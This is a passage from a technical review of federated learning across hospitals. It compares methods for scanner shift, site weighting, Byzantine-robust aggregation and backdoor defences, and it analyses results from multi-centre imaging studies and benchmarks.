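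FDSE can also adapt without labels. The new site freezes the rest of the network and trains only the erasers, to bring its feature statistics closer to the global ones. Wang and colleagues left out one domain at a time and tested on it:

| Method | Office-Caltech10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 67.0% | 52.7% |
| FedBN | 66.6% | 54.9% |
| FDSE before adapting | 66.9% | 53.2% |
| FDSE after adapting | 75.5% | 56.9% |

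Without adaptation, FDSE was no better than FedBN, so most of its gain came from adapting. The gain on Office-Caltech10 is less certain than it looks because some of the test sets were probably small. The DSLR scores are all multiples of 1/15 and the webcam scores are all multiples of 1/29, which suggests test sets of 15 and 29 images. Matching the statistics could also erase a real difference between patients, as local normalisation can.

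Fed-ADE, by Park and colleagues, adapts shared and personal layers to unlabelled data after deployment. It first estimates the current mix of classes from the model's predictions and known error rates. Suppose a model flags 90% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones, and it now flags 34% of all lesions. If $p$ is the malignant share, then $0.9p+0.2(1-p)=0.34$, so $p=0.2$. Each site reweights its earlier labelled examples to match this mix and trains all its layers. The server averages the shared layers. Each site then freezes the shared layers and retrains its personal ones. The learning rate depends on the measured shift, as described earlier.

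The estimate assumes that each kind of lesion still looks the same, but a new scanner can change their appearance. If the malignant share stays at 20% but the new scanner makes the model flag 40% of benign lesions, the model flags 50% of all lesions. The estimate then gives a malignant share of 43%, and the site would train its model for a population it doesn't have. Park and colleagues report improvements under changes in appearance as well as in class mix, but a hospital that has replaced a scanner should still check the estimate against a few labelled cases before using it.

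### Grouping similar sites

Clustered federated learning is a compromise between one shared model and a separate part for each site. The server groups similar sites, and each group trains its own model. A small hospital can then train with other hospitals that have the same kind of scanner instead of fitting its own layers alone.

The main difficulty is deciding which sites are similar. *FEDDAG* (Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of evidence. Each site trains alone for two short rounds and sends a random 1% to 2% of its update, and the server measures the angles between these updates. Each site also sends a few principal vectors per class, which are the main directions in its images of that class. The server compares the sites class by class, so two hospitals that give similar images different labels won't look alike. It learns how much weight to give each kind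 of evidence for each site, then tries several groupings and picks the number of groups automatically.

Separate groups learn nothing from one another, so FedDAG gives each group's model two feature extractors. The group's own sites train one, and sites from selected other groups train the other. The classifier uses the features of both. On CIFAR-10 with label skew and uneven dataset sizes, FedDAG reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for PACFL and 89.7% for IFCA. PACFL groups sites by their data alone, while IFCA groups them by the loss of each group's model. This test did not cover scanner differences, where the sites' classes match and only the images differ.

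The principal vectors raise a privacy concern for hospitals. Pramanik and colleagues point out that the vectors are combinations of images, not actual records. But if a site has only one patient with a diagnosis, the single principal vector for that class is a rescaled copy of that patient's image. Hospitals could use features instead of pixels and leave out rare classes, though this would make the comparison less complete.

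Clustering also gives little help to the hospital that needs it most, the only one with an unusual scanner. That hospital either forms a group of one, which amounts to training alone, or joins a group that doesn't suit it. FedDAG's second extractor reduces this problem. A new hospital without labels can't join a FedDAG group in the usual way, since both the class-by-class comparison and the training updates require labels. The hospital would have to compare its unlabelled feature statistics with those of each group, which can again fail to distinguish a different scanner from different patients.

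## How much weight an unusual site should get

A hospital whose scanner is unlike any other in the federation has no similar sites to group with, so it usually has to share a model with all the other hospitals. The server must then decide how much that hospital's local model counts in the average. A higher weight makes the shared model fit its patients better, but it also leaves the other hospitals less protected if the difference comes from faulty data or an attacker.

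Suppose one parameter has the values 1.1, 1.0 and 2.0 in the local models of three hospitals. The plain average is 1.37. Fed-LWR, a method that gives more weight to sites that differ from the rest, could set the parameter to 1.71. The median, a common safeguard, would set it to 1.1. Neither method uses any information about why the third hospital differs.

### Weighting by loss or by contribution

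The simplest sign that a model serves a site badly is a high loss there. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, replace the average loss with

$$\sum_k\frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

where $p_k$ is site $k$'s usual weight and $F_k$ its loss. The gradient of each term is $p_kF_k^q\nabla F_k$, so a site's pull on the model grows with its loss. If three sites have equal weights, gradients of similar size, and losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, then with $q=1$ they supply 20%, 20% and 60% of the combined gradient. With $q=0$ the objective is the same as FedAvg's, and a very large $q$ comes close to minimising the worst site's loss alone.

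In the two-hospital linear example, pooled training gave errors of 0.281 at A and 0.083 at B. The best model for $q=1$ has errors of 0.23 at A and 0.15 at B, and for very large $q$ both errors are 0.20. Going from pooled training to very large $q$ therefore lowers the error at A but raises it at B, and the average error rises from 0.18 to 0.20.

q-FedAvg lets each site train for several epochs as usual, then multiplies the site's change in parameters by $F_k^q$. Each site also sends a number that the server uses to adjust the step length, because raising the loss to a power makes the objective steeper or flatter. Across several benchmarks, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues reduced the variance of accuracy between participants by 45% on average while keeping the same average accuracy.

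A high loss may only mean that a site's images are hard. Jiang, Roth and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation*, instead estimate what each site adds to the others. Their method, FedCE, takes two measurements at each site in every round:

- the difference in direction between the site's update and the combined update of the other sites, calculated as one minus the cosine of the angle between them
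- the error, on the site's own validation images, of a model averaged from the other sites alone

FedCE scales each of its two measurements to add up to 1 across sites, then multiplies or adds them. A site's weight is proportional to the running total of its combined score over all rounds.

In a test with retinal photographs from six sources, one source differed so much from the others that its Dice score was 40.8 under FedAvg, compared with 79.8 for a model trained only on its own data. Giving that source more weight raised its score to 44.7 with q-FedAvg and 57.3 with FedCE, which recovered less than half the loss. The average over all six sites was 78.3 for FedAvg, 83.1 for FedCE and 86.5 for sites training alone. On prostate MRI, where the six sources were more alike, FedCE scored only 0.5 points higher than FedAvg.

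### Fed-LWR and separate weights for each layer

Sites can differ more in some layers than in others, so Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A New Perspective to Boost Performance Fairness For Medical Federated Learning*, give each site a separate weight in every layer. Their method, Fed-LWR, works in this way:

1. The sites train locally and send in their models. The server averages them with equal weights to make a temporary global model, called the anchor.
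2. The server sends the anchor to every site. Each site runs its own training images through the anchor and its local model, and calculates the CKA similarity between the two at every layer.
3. The sites send back their CKA scores, one per layer.
4. The server averages the local models again, giving site $k$ this weight in layer $m$:

$$\rho_k^m=\frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}_k^m}{\sum_i\,(1-\mathrm{CKA}_i^m)}$$

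The next round starts from the second average. If three sites have CKA scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.65 in some layer, the differences from 1 are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.35. Dividing each difference by their sum, 0.5, gives weights of 10%, 20% and 70%. For the parameter with values 1.1, 1.0 and 2.0, the weighted average is 1.71.

The weights depend only on the ratios between these differences. Scores of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.996 would give the third site two thirds of the weight, although all three local models are almost identical to the anchor. This does little harm when the models are so similar, but the weights may then reflect random variation more than differences between scanners.

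Yan and colleagues tested Fed-LWR with a U-Net trained for 200 rounds of one epoch. The table shows the average Dice score over the sites, with the standard deviation between sites in brackets:

| Method | Prostate MRI, six sites | Retinal photographs, four sites |
|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 88.16 (3.46) | 85.10 (7.31) |
| FedAvg | 88.78 (4.54) | 84.63 (7.79) |
| q-FedAvg | 88.88 (3.67) | 85.41 (6.32) |
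| FedCE, multiplied | 91.57 (1.65) | 86.01 (5.26) |
| FedCE, added | 90.69 (2.15) | 86.21 (5.73) |
| Fed-LWR | 93.25 (0.97) | 87.17 (5.08) |

Fed-LWR raised the worst prostate site's score from 80.7 under FedAvg to 92.2, and the worst retinal site's from 72.7 to 79.4. One retinal site still lost 1.6 points by joining the federation, scoring 92.6 with its own model and 91.0 with Fed-LWR.

Yan and colleagues tested two variants of the method. Replacing CKA with cosine similarity gave a prostate average of 90.36 (3.62). Using CKA from only the last encoder layer and giving each site a single weight for the whole model gave 91.70 (2.12). The second variant achieved about two thirds of the full method's gain over FedAvg, and separate weights for each layer added the rest.

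The researchers do not report how much their results vary between runs. Results for the same method also vary between studies. FedCE beat FedAvg by 2.8 points on prostate MRI in this study, but by only 0.5 in its original tests.

Fed-LWR also needs more communication and computation than FedAvg. Each site downloads two models per round instead of one and runs its training images through both the anchor and its local model. The CKA calculation compares every pair of images, so for 1,000 images it needs matrices with a million entries at each layer. Yan and colleagues don't measure this overhead, though they found that Fed-LWR converged after about 90 rounds, sooner than FedAvg or FedCE.

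### Tests since 2024

Newer evidence for giving unusual sites more weight is weaker. *MedFL-Stress* (Naseer, Azhar and Butt, 2026) divided 314 brain tumour cases evenly among four simulated sites. One site kept its MRI scans unchanged, while the others received altered contrast, a different scale and offset, or added noise and blur. The scans therefore differed in appearance between sites, but the sites hardly differed in size or patients, which is rare in this literature.

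In a single run, the Dice scores of the best and worst sites differed by 0.055 under pooled training and by 0.085 under FedAvg, so most of the gap was present without federated training. In five further runs on smaller samples, the worst site scored 0.508 with q-FedAvg and 0.502 with FedAvg, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p=0.436$). The gap between the best and worst sites was slightly larger with q-FedAvg. FedProx was the only method that differed significantly from FedAvg, and it made the worst site worse. The study has no local-only baseline, so it can't show whether joining the federation helped the worst site.

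FedHEAL, by Chen and colleagues, accounts for the variety of domains when averaging and limits each site's local updates to the parameters that matter for its own domain. F2DC, by Wang, Shen and colleagues, bases its weights only on dataset sizes, so an unusual scanner doesn't change a hospital's weight.

### Rules that limit outliers

Fed-LWR would also give a high weight to a hospital whose images or labels are corrupted, because faulty data can change features as much as a new scanner does. Each site calculates its own CKA scores, so a dishonest site could report false ones.

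Researchers call a site Byzantine if it may send arbitrary updates, whether through malice or a fault such as a wrongly calibrated scanner. Robust aggregation rules replace the average with an aggregate that a few such sites cannot move far. The server chooses $f$, the number of Byzantine sites it wants to tolerate among $n$.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across the sites. The trimmed mean discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With three sites and $f=1$, both rules set the example parameter to 1.1, and would do so even if the third hospital's value were 200. They use the third hospital's value for a parameter only when it lies between the other two, so they discard it where that hospital needs a higher or lower value than both.

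Krum selects one complete local model. It adds up each model's squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and picks the model with the lowest total. With three sites and $f=1$, there are no neighbours to count, and Krum needs at least $2f+3$ sites, which is five here. If two more hospitals joined, with values of 0.9 and 1.1, each model would have two neighbours. The hospitals at 1.1 would have the lowest total, 0.01, and the third hospital would have the highest, 1.62. Krum would set the parameter to 1.1 and ignore the third hospital.

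Centred clipping is gentler. It measures each site's distance from a reference point, such as the previous aggregate, and shortens any distance longer than a limit $\tau$ before averaging. If the reference is 1.1 and $\tau=0.2$, the three original hospitals differ from it by 0, $-0.1$ and 0.9. Clipping reduces the 0.9 to 0.2 and the result is 1.13, so the third hospital still moves the average, but only slightly.

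### The floor on the error

Robust aggregation rules can fail even when every site is honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, divided handwritten digits by class among 20 sites and made some digits much rarer than others. With no faulty sites, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the sites' models, reached 82.6%. Centred clipping matched plain averaging.

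They also proved that no rule can fully solve the problem. Suppose four hospitals have losses that are lowest when a parameter is 0, and a fifth has a loss of the same shape that is lowest at 1. The server knows only that one hospital might be faulty. If all five are honest, the best shared value is 0.2. If the fifth is faulty, the best value is 0. The server receives the same information in both cases and must give the same answer, so in one of them it is wrong by at least 0.1, however long training lasts.

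In general, let $\delta$ be the share of faulty sites, $\mu$ the smallest curvature of the honest sites' losses, and $\zeta^2$ a limit on the average squared difference between an honest site's gradient and the honest average. For any algorithm there are losses for which the excess error is at least of the order

$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

If the fifth hospital's best value were 2 instead of 1, the unavoidable distance would double to 0.2 and the excess loss would quadruple. So any robust rule has a weaker guarantee when the honest hospitals differ more.

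The floor disappears if one model is best at every honest site, because all their gradients are zero there. With quadratic losses, the same condition prevents lasting harm from drift. A network large enough to distinguish the scanners might nearly meet this condition, but the shared linear model for the two hospitals does not.

#### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues propose shuffling the sites randomly in each round, averaging their updates in small groups called buckets, and applying the robust rule to the bucket averages. With buckets of $s$ sites, the variance between inputs falls by a factor of $s$, but a faulty site contaminates its whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can be $s$ times as high. In the digit test, buckets of two raised accuracy from 89.9% to 93.3% for Krum, from 80.4% to 95.6% for the median and from 82.6% to 97.3% for the geometric median.

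This helps when all the sites differ from one another, as they did in that test, but not when one unusual hospital is among similar ones. If five hospitals have a value of 1 and a sixth has 2, any division into pairs gives averages of 1, 1 and 1.5, and the median is still 1. A small consortium also has too few sites, because the number of buckets has to exceed $2f$. Four hospitals in pairs make only two buckets, too few to tolerate even one faulty site.

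### What honest hospitals lose

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested these rules on three medical datasets divided by real hospital or region. The tasks were diagnosing heart disease at four hospitals, predicting breast cancer survival in six regions, and classifying skin lesions at the six FedISIC centres. All the models were linear, and those for skin lesions used features from a frozen pretrained network. The table shows results with equal site weights when no site was faulty but the server defended against one. Each score is an average over 20 runs, and higher is better.

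| Rule | Heart disease, average | Cancer survival, average | Skin lesions, average | Skin lesions, worst centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 | 43.8 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 | 37.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 | 39.5 |
| Krum | Too few sites | 69.0 | 23.2 | 17.7 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 | 37.8 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 | 43.5 |

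On the skin lesion data, every aggregation rule except centred clipping lowered accuracy at the worst centre by at least four points. On the heart disease data, the median did better than plain averaging.

The rules gave less weight to the hospitals whose updates were furthest from the rest, which weren't always the smallest. In the heart disease federation, the Swiss hospital, with 30 training patients, had only about half its nominal influence under the median. Among the skin lesion centres, the largest also lost influence while the smallest gained, so an unusual hospital may be the one that supplies most of the data. With the geometric median, accuracy at the smallest centre rose from 76.6% to 91.3%.

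A median weighted by sample count takes the value at which the running total of weights reaches half. The largest skin lesion centre has 53% of the images, so the weighted median always equals that centre's model and the other five have no effect. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 74.3% with sample-weighted averaging and 43.1% with the weighted median.

Excluding a large hospital also hurts the others. When the heart disease hospital with 41% of the patients turned hostile, the median's accuracy at the remaining three fell by about 19 points. Malkani found the same drop after training the federation without that hospital, so the whole loss came from missing honest data. The server would do the same damage if it excluded that hospital by mistake. The excluded hospital would lose accuracy too, because models trained without a hospital scored up to 34 points lower on its patients in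 the heart disease federation and up to 42 points lower in the skin lesion one.

Robust aggregation rules can make some attacks more harmful. One attack kept the hostile update within the hospitals' natural variation. It lowered accuracy at the worst-performing honest hospital in a heart disease task by 0.3 points under plain averaging and by 9.5 points under the median.

Other defences try to identify hostile sites and reject their updates, but they often reject honest updates too. *FedSurrogate* (2026) compares defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model. Three defences that caught most attackers, FedGrad, FLAME and a version of Snowball, also rejected more than 31%, 48% and 87% of honest updates respectively. The paper's own defence rejected between 1% and 9%.

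An average rejection rate can hide what happens to individual sites. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) reports that its defence rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall but 69.2% of those from five particular sites. In one of six experiments, it rejected updates from five recurring honest sites 83% of the time. These rates probably reflect differences in class mix more than in appearance, because researchers usually divide image benchmarks among sites by class. They still show that the same few honest sites can lose most of their influence.

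### When unusual and faulty sites occur together

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, tested what happens when a federation contains both kinds of site. They divided skin lesion photographs among 20 simulated sites and added noise to the images at a fifth of them, to stand for rare but honest data. About a tenth of the sites had ordinary images with wrong labels. The table shows accuracy on either noisy or clean test images, whichever was lower:

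| Method | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|
| FedAvg | 37.8% |
| q-FedAvg | 43.4% |
| q-FedAvg with the median | 38.7% |
| FedCE | 42.0% |
| FedCE with the geometric median | 39.0% |
| H-nobs, given the number of mislabelled sites | 47.4% |
| FedPCA, dropping suspect sites | 54.4% |

Adding a robust rule to q-FedAvg or FedCE removed most of the gain. Wu, Yan and colleagues explain that the noisy and the mislabelled sites both have a high loss. A method that favours high losses therefore gives both kinds of site more weight, and one that suppresses outliers gives them less.

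FedPCA also groups each site's images by their features, without using the labels, and measures how far apart the groups' averages are. If the images are hard but correctly labelled, the groups are close together and the loss is high. If the images are mislabelled, the loss is high even though the groups are well separated. The server fits three normal distributions to the sites' losses and separations, and treats the sites in the distribution with an unexpectedly high loss for its separation as mislabelled. It then drops these sites or keeps only the images that the model classifies confidently.

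Part of the improvement may come from sharpness-aware minimisation, a general training technique that FedPCA also uses. The grouping would also be unreliable in a small consortium, because the three distributions have 17 parameters and six hospitals supply only 12 numbers per round. Under concept shift, a hospital's data could look mislabelled because it grades lesions on a different scale, even if its doctors follow that scale correctly.

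### Telling an unusual scanner from a fault

The lower bound applies even if an algorithm has full access to every site's loss, so a hospital consortium needs outside information. Scanner records are the easiest to obtain, since image files normally include the machine's maker, model and settings. If a hospital is the only one with a particular scanner, it is unsurprising that its features differ. But the records don't show that the scanner is working properly or that the labels are right, and a compromised hospital could falsify them. Malkani raises a similar concern about reported sample sizes, which a hostile site could inflate to gain weight.

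The server can also test each local model on a small set of images with trusted labels. However, *FedGuard* (2025) points out that such defences become much less effective when sites' data differ strongly. In the mammography study, for example, a network trained only on film did little better than guessing on digital images, so a digital test set would make an honest film hospital's model look useless. The trusted images would have to cover every type of scanner in the federation, including rare ones.

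Consistency over rounds is a weak clue to whether an unusual site's data is sound, because an unusual scanner and a permanent fault would both persist. Pérez-Corral and colleagues describe the data of the altered site in their detection test as "corrupted or significantly shifted", so their signal can't distinguish corruption from shift. A sudden change at a previously stable hospital is more informative, because staff can check whether it coincides with a new machine, a software update or a change in how they export labels.

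*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) repeats its detection in every round, because permanently removing a flagged site could exclude an honest one. This protects an honest site that the defence flags once by mistake, but not one that looks unusual in every round.

The identity of the hospitals may be the most useful information. Unlike a federation of millions of phones, a consortium of ten hospitals can verify each member, sign contracts with it and call it to ask about its data. Staff at the flagged hospital can compare a sample of images with the recorded labels without sending anything out. Knowing the members makes invented participants and deliberate attacks less likely, but it doesn't rule out a compromised computer or an honest mistake, such as swapping the codes for two diagnoses, so the consortium still needs the checks. *Fairness in Federated Learning*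 (2025) stresses that defences against faulty sites are not neutral, and warns that schemes for rewarding contributions can punish honest sites that don't conform.

While the hospital checks its data, the server could use centred clipping, which barely reduced performance in Malkani's tests when all the sites were honest. The hospital would still contribute to the shared layers, but clipping would limit how far one faulty round could move them. The hospital could also keep its normalisation layers or other small corrections local, so that if its data turn out to be faulty, the errors in those layers will not have reached the other hospitals.

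## Results from multi-hospital studies

Most federated tests on hospital data are simulations on collected datasets. Simulations allow a comparison with pooled training, which privacy rules usually prevent in a real federation. They leave out site downtime and local data rules, but the averaging works the same way.

### Training alone or together

FLamby, a 2022 benchmark, contains seven health datasets divided by their real sources, including the FedISIC skin lesion images and heart disease records from four hospitals. In tests by Elhussein and colleagues, FedAvg did worse on average than local-only training on both kinds of data.

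A much larger simulation gave a better result for federated training. Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*, used 612,444 chest X-rays from five public collections. The networks had to recognise six findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, or the absence of any abnormality. In each round of FedAvg, every site trained for one epoch. The table shows the average AUC, in percent:

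| Site | Training images | ResNet-50 alone | ResNet-50, FedAvg | Transformer alone | Transformer, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, Vietnam | 15,000 | 88.7 | 94.4 | 91.3 | 95.3 |
| ChestX-ray14, US | 86,524 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| PadChest, Spain | 88,480 | 88.3 | 89.3 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| CheXpert, US | 128,356 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR, US | 170,153 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 82.7 |

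The three smaller sites gained, but the two largest did not. The Vietnamese site gained the most, although weighting by sample count would give it only 3% of the average. Averages also hide losses on single findings. With ResNet-50, CheXpert's AUC for pneumonia fell from 76.4% to 73.8% while its overall average stayed the same.

Small sites do not always gain from federated learning. In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample from three real institutions, each running the software behind its own firewall. Site A held scans from an earlier trial sponsored by the drug company Roche, Site B was an academic centre in Switzerland, and Site C was one in Germany. The sites trained nnU-Net, a segmentation program that configures itself to the data, to outline brain lesions on MRI, using FedAvg for 50 rounds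 of one local epoch each.

| Site | Training and validation cases | Test cases | Scanner makers | Federated Dice | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 44 | Siemens, Philips, GE | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| B | 247 | 78 | Siemens | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| C | 28 | 10 | Siemens | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

A model trained only on Site A's 105 cases reached a Dice score of 0.88 there, eight points above the federated model. The federated model missed less lesion tissue (sensitivity 0.89, compared with 0.85), but about a quarter of what it marked was not lesion, compared with a tenth for the local model. Sites B and C had no local-only model for comparison, because training one needs machine-learning staff at each site. Their lower scores therefore don't show that joining the federation harmed them. Site C's lesions, for instance, had about half the median volume of Site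 A's, and a small outlining error lowers Dice more on a small lesion.

Scanner differences also do not fully explain the gap. All the machines had 3 T magnets, and Site A's mix of scanners included the Siemens Skyra, which Sites B and C used. Hindawi and colleagues acknowledge that different annotation habits could account for much of the gap.

Hindawi and colleagues report that performance dropped abruptly in preliminary runs with more than one local epoch per round, but they give no figures. This agrees with the benchmark finding that longer local training makes averaging more damaging. An nnU-Net epoch is a fixed 250 batches regardless of dataset size, so unequal step counts can't have caused the drop. Training beyond 50 rounds improved performance at some sites and worsened it at others, so the consortium's choice of when to stop affected which hospitals benefited.

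#### Pancreatic cancer at three German hospitals

*Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* (Bhalla, Dueñas Gaviria et al., 2026) compared local-only, pooled and several kinds of federated training for predicting whether pancreatic cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The data were CT scans of 546 patients from Bonn, Berlin and Göttingen. The federation was probably simulated, since the study also trained on the pooled scans. Each version fine-tuned every layer of CT-FM, a network pretrained on 148,000 CT scans.

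The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on positive patients and its accuracy on negative patients. Guessing, or giving every patient the same answer, scores 0.50.

| Training | Berlin | Göttingen | Bonn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| FedAvg | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| FedBN | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| FedALA | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
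| FedDisco | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Proposed method | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

FedAvg scored below 0.50 at all three hospitals. Pooled training beat local-only training at each one, so the other hospitals' data contained useful information that FedAvg failed to extract.

The test sets are too small to support strong conclusions. Berlin and Bonn each had only ten test patients without metastases, so misclassifying one of them changes a site's balanced accuracy by five percentage points. The proposed method correctly classified 68 of the 108 test patients, fewer than the 74 that would have been correct if every patient had been labeled positive.

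Across the hospital studies, joining a federation seems to help most when a site has too few examples for its task and the other sites label in the same way, so there is no simple rule based on site size. FedAvg beat local-only training at three of the four ABIDE I hospitals and at neither of the two mammography sites. A segmentation model gets thousands of labelled voxels from every scan, which may be why Site A did well alone with only 105 cases.

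### How often corrections beat FedAvg

The method that Bhalla and colleagues propose changes the server's averaging weights. If $n_k$ is the number of training patients at site $k$, its weight is proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\;n_k-a\,d_k-\gamma\,\Delta_k+b\big)$$

Here $d_k$ measures how far the site's mix of positive and negative patients is from an even split, and $\Delta_k$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the site's classifier weights and the global ones. The rule thus gives an unusual site less influence, whereas Fed-LWR gives it more.

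The formula's effect depends on whether $n_k$ is a site's number of patients or its share of all patients. The printed formula uses the number. The final settings were $a=b=0.1$ and $\gamma=10$, and the hospitals had roughly 114 to 142 training patients. With these values, if Bonn had a $\Delta_k$ of 0.1 and the others had 0, Bonn's weight would fall only from 33.0% to 32.8%. The gain over FedAvg would then need another explanation, such as variation between runs. If $n_k$ is the share, a site would lose all its weight once $\Delta_k$ passed about 0.04.

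#### Cone-beam CT

FedProx made almost no difference in a study of radiotherapy images. Raggio, Zaffino and Spadea (2026), in *A privacy-preserving federated learning framework for generalizable CBCT to synthetic CT translation*, worked with cone-beam CT, the quick scan that a treatment machine takes while the patient lies on the table. Its intensities are too unreliable for calculating radiation doses, so a network converts it into an image resembling an ordinary CT scan. Raggio and colleagues simulated three training centres and kept a fourth, Centre A, for testing. The table shows the average error in Hounsfield units (HU):

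| Centre | Role | Cone-beam scanner | Test patients | FedAvg | FedProx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unseen | Elekta | 60 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| B | Training | Elekta | 4 | 81.9 | 85.9 |
| C | Training | Elekta | 4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| E | Training | Varian | 4 | 75.6 | 74.2 |

Raggio and colleagues chose this strength for FedProx's proximal term because training settled faster and more steadily, not because the images were better. They also found that training was less stable with one local epoch per round than with two or three, whereas extra epochs had ruined the multiple sclerosis model, so the amount of local training evidently has to be tuned for each task. The study didn't compare federated training with local-only or pooled training, so it can't show whether the three centres benefited from federation.

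#### The brain tumour challenge

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge is the best public comparison of averaging rules on hospital data, because every team uses the same network and is tested on the same hidden scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 edition. In its first task, seven teams simulated federated training on MRI scans of brain tumours from 23 sites. Six of the seven averaged the sites' models using a combination of several weights for each site. One weight was the number of cases, as in FedAvg. Others depended on recent validation loss or fell as a site's model moved away from the average.

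Some teams' adaptive weights beat FedAvg in their own experiments, but their set-ups differed too much to identify a best method. The seventh team used a method from multi-objective optimisation and reported worse results than FedAvg. The top-ranked team trained only at the six largest sites, which worked well for a score that combined accuracy with simulated training time but would work poorly for a small hospital with an unusual scanner.

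The 2024 edition had six teams and again simulated the sites. Linardos, Pati and colleagues (2025) report in *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* that the winner set its weights with a PID controller, an engineering rule that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The winner's average Dice scores were 0.73, 0.76 and 0.75 for the three tumour regions, which Linardos and colleagues describe as an improvement on earlier winners.

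The next edition of the challenge, FeTS++, has no results yet, but its data show how uneven a realistic federation is. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) lists 26 training sites with between 4 and 542 cases each, 19 of them with fewer than 50. In a new task, the network must distinguish glioma from meningioma, two kinds of brain tumour. Sixteen sites have only gliomas and two have only meningiomas, so a network could do well by recognising the site instead of the tumour. Tang and colleagues score the task with measures that correct for unequal numbers of the two tumours, but a network using this shortcut would still score well if the test hospitals had the same pattern.

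#### Who reports the gains

In the hospital studies, how much a correction helped depended a good deal on who tested it. Fed-LWR and FedIAT gained several Dice points in their developers' own tests, but existing methods gained little or nothing in the tests by Ali, Raggio, Naseer and their colleagues. Researchers naturally spend more effort on making their own method work. FedCE is an exception, since it also did well when Yan and colleagues used it as a comparison.

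### Hospitals that took no part in training

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues left out one of five X-ray collections at a time. They trained a federated model on 15,000 images from each of the other four and compared it with models trained on 60,000 images from a single collection, or 15,000 for the Vietnamese collection, which had no more. With ResNet-50, the federated model had the higher average AUC in 17 of 20 comparisons.

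The federated model did not always beat the best single-source model. On CheXpert, it scored 74.5%, while a model trained only on MIMIC-CXR scored 76.5%. The same software extracted both datasets' labels from radiologists' reports, which may matter more than any similarity between the images. When every site contributed all its images, the federated model beat each single-source model at all five unseen sites, but it had also trained on more images than any of them, so that result reflects quantity as well as variety.

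In the cone-beam study, the error at unseen Centre A was 75 HU, within the 64 to 86 HU range at the training centres. Raggio and colleagues interpret this as generalisation across scanner types. But Centre A used the same family of cone-beam scanners as Centres B and C, and the only different scanner, at Centre E, was included in training. Holding out Centre E instead would have been a harder and more informative test.

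The second task of the 2022 FeTS challenge was the broadest test on unseen hospitals, though its networks were not federated. The organisers sent 41 networks, all trained on centrally pooled data, to 32 institutions on six continents. Of these institutions, 24 had contributed no training data. The top-ranked network had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions. Scores differed far more between hospitals than between the best networks, and serious failures occurred both at hospitals in the training data and at new ones. Training on a large and varied pooled dataset therefore did not prevent poor results at some hospitals, and a federated model that matched pooled training would have the same problem.

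Only one of the 41 networks addressed domain shift directly. It recomputed its batch normalisation statistics on the test images, and it finished ninth.

### Whether large pretrained models remove the problem

A foundation model is a network pretrained on a very large collection of data, usually without labels, that others adapt to their own tasks. In the pancreatic study, the features of one such model, CT-FM, formed separate clusters for the three hospitals' patients despite its broad pretraining. The clusters were present before any fine-tuning, even though Bhalla and colleagues had already resampled every scan and normalised its intensities.

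Pathology provides more evidence, because researchers have compared many such models side by side. The models turn a small tile of a tissue slide into a feature vector, which a hospital can use to train a simple classifier. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that the features still contained distinct hospital signatures, which could cause misclassifications and remained after stain normalisation. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) likewise identified the source institution from the features of three leading models.

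de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, put numbers on the problem. They took 2,000 tiles from slides of five cancer types at five centres and computed features with ten foundation models. A linear classifier predicted the centre with an accuracy of 93% to 99%, and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. They tested on tiles held out from training, ten of which came from each slide. If tiles from one slide fell on both sides of the split, recognising the slide would have raised both figures.

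Their robustness index looks at each tile's 50 nearest neighbours in feature space:

$$R=\frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

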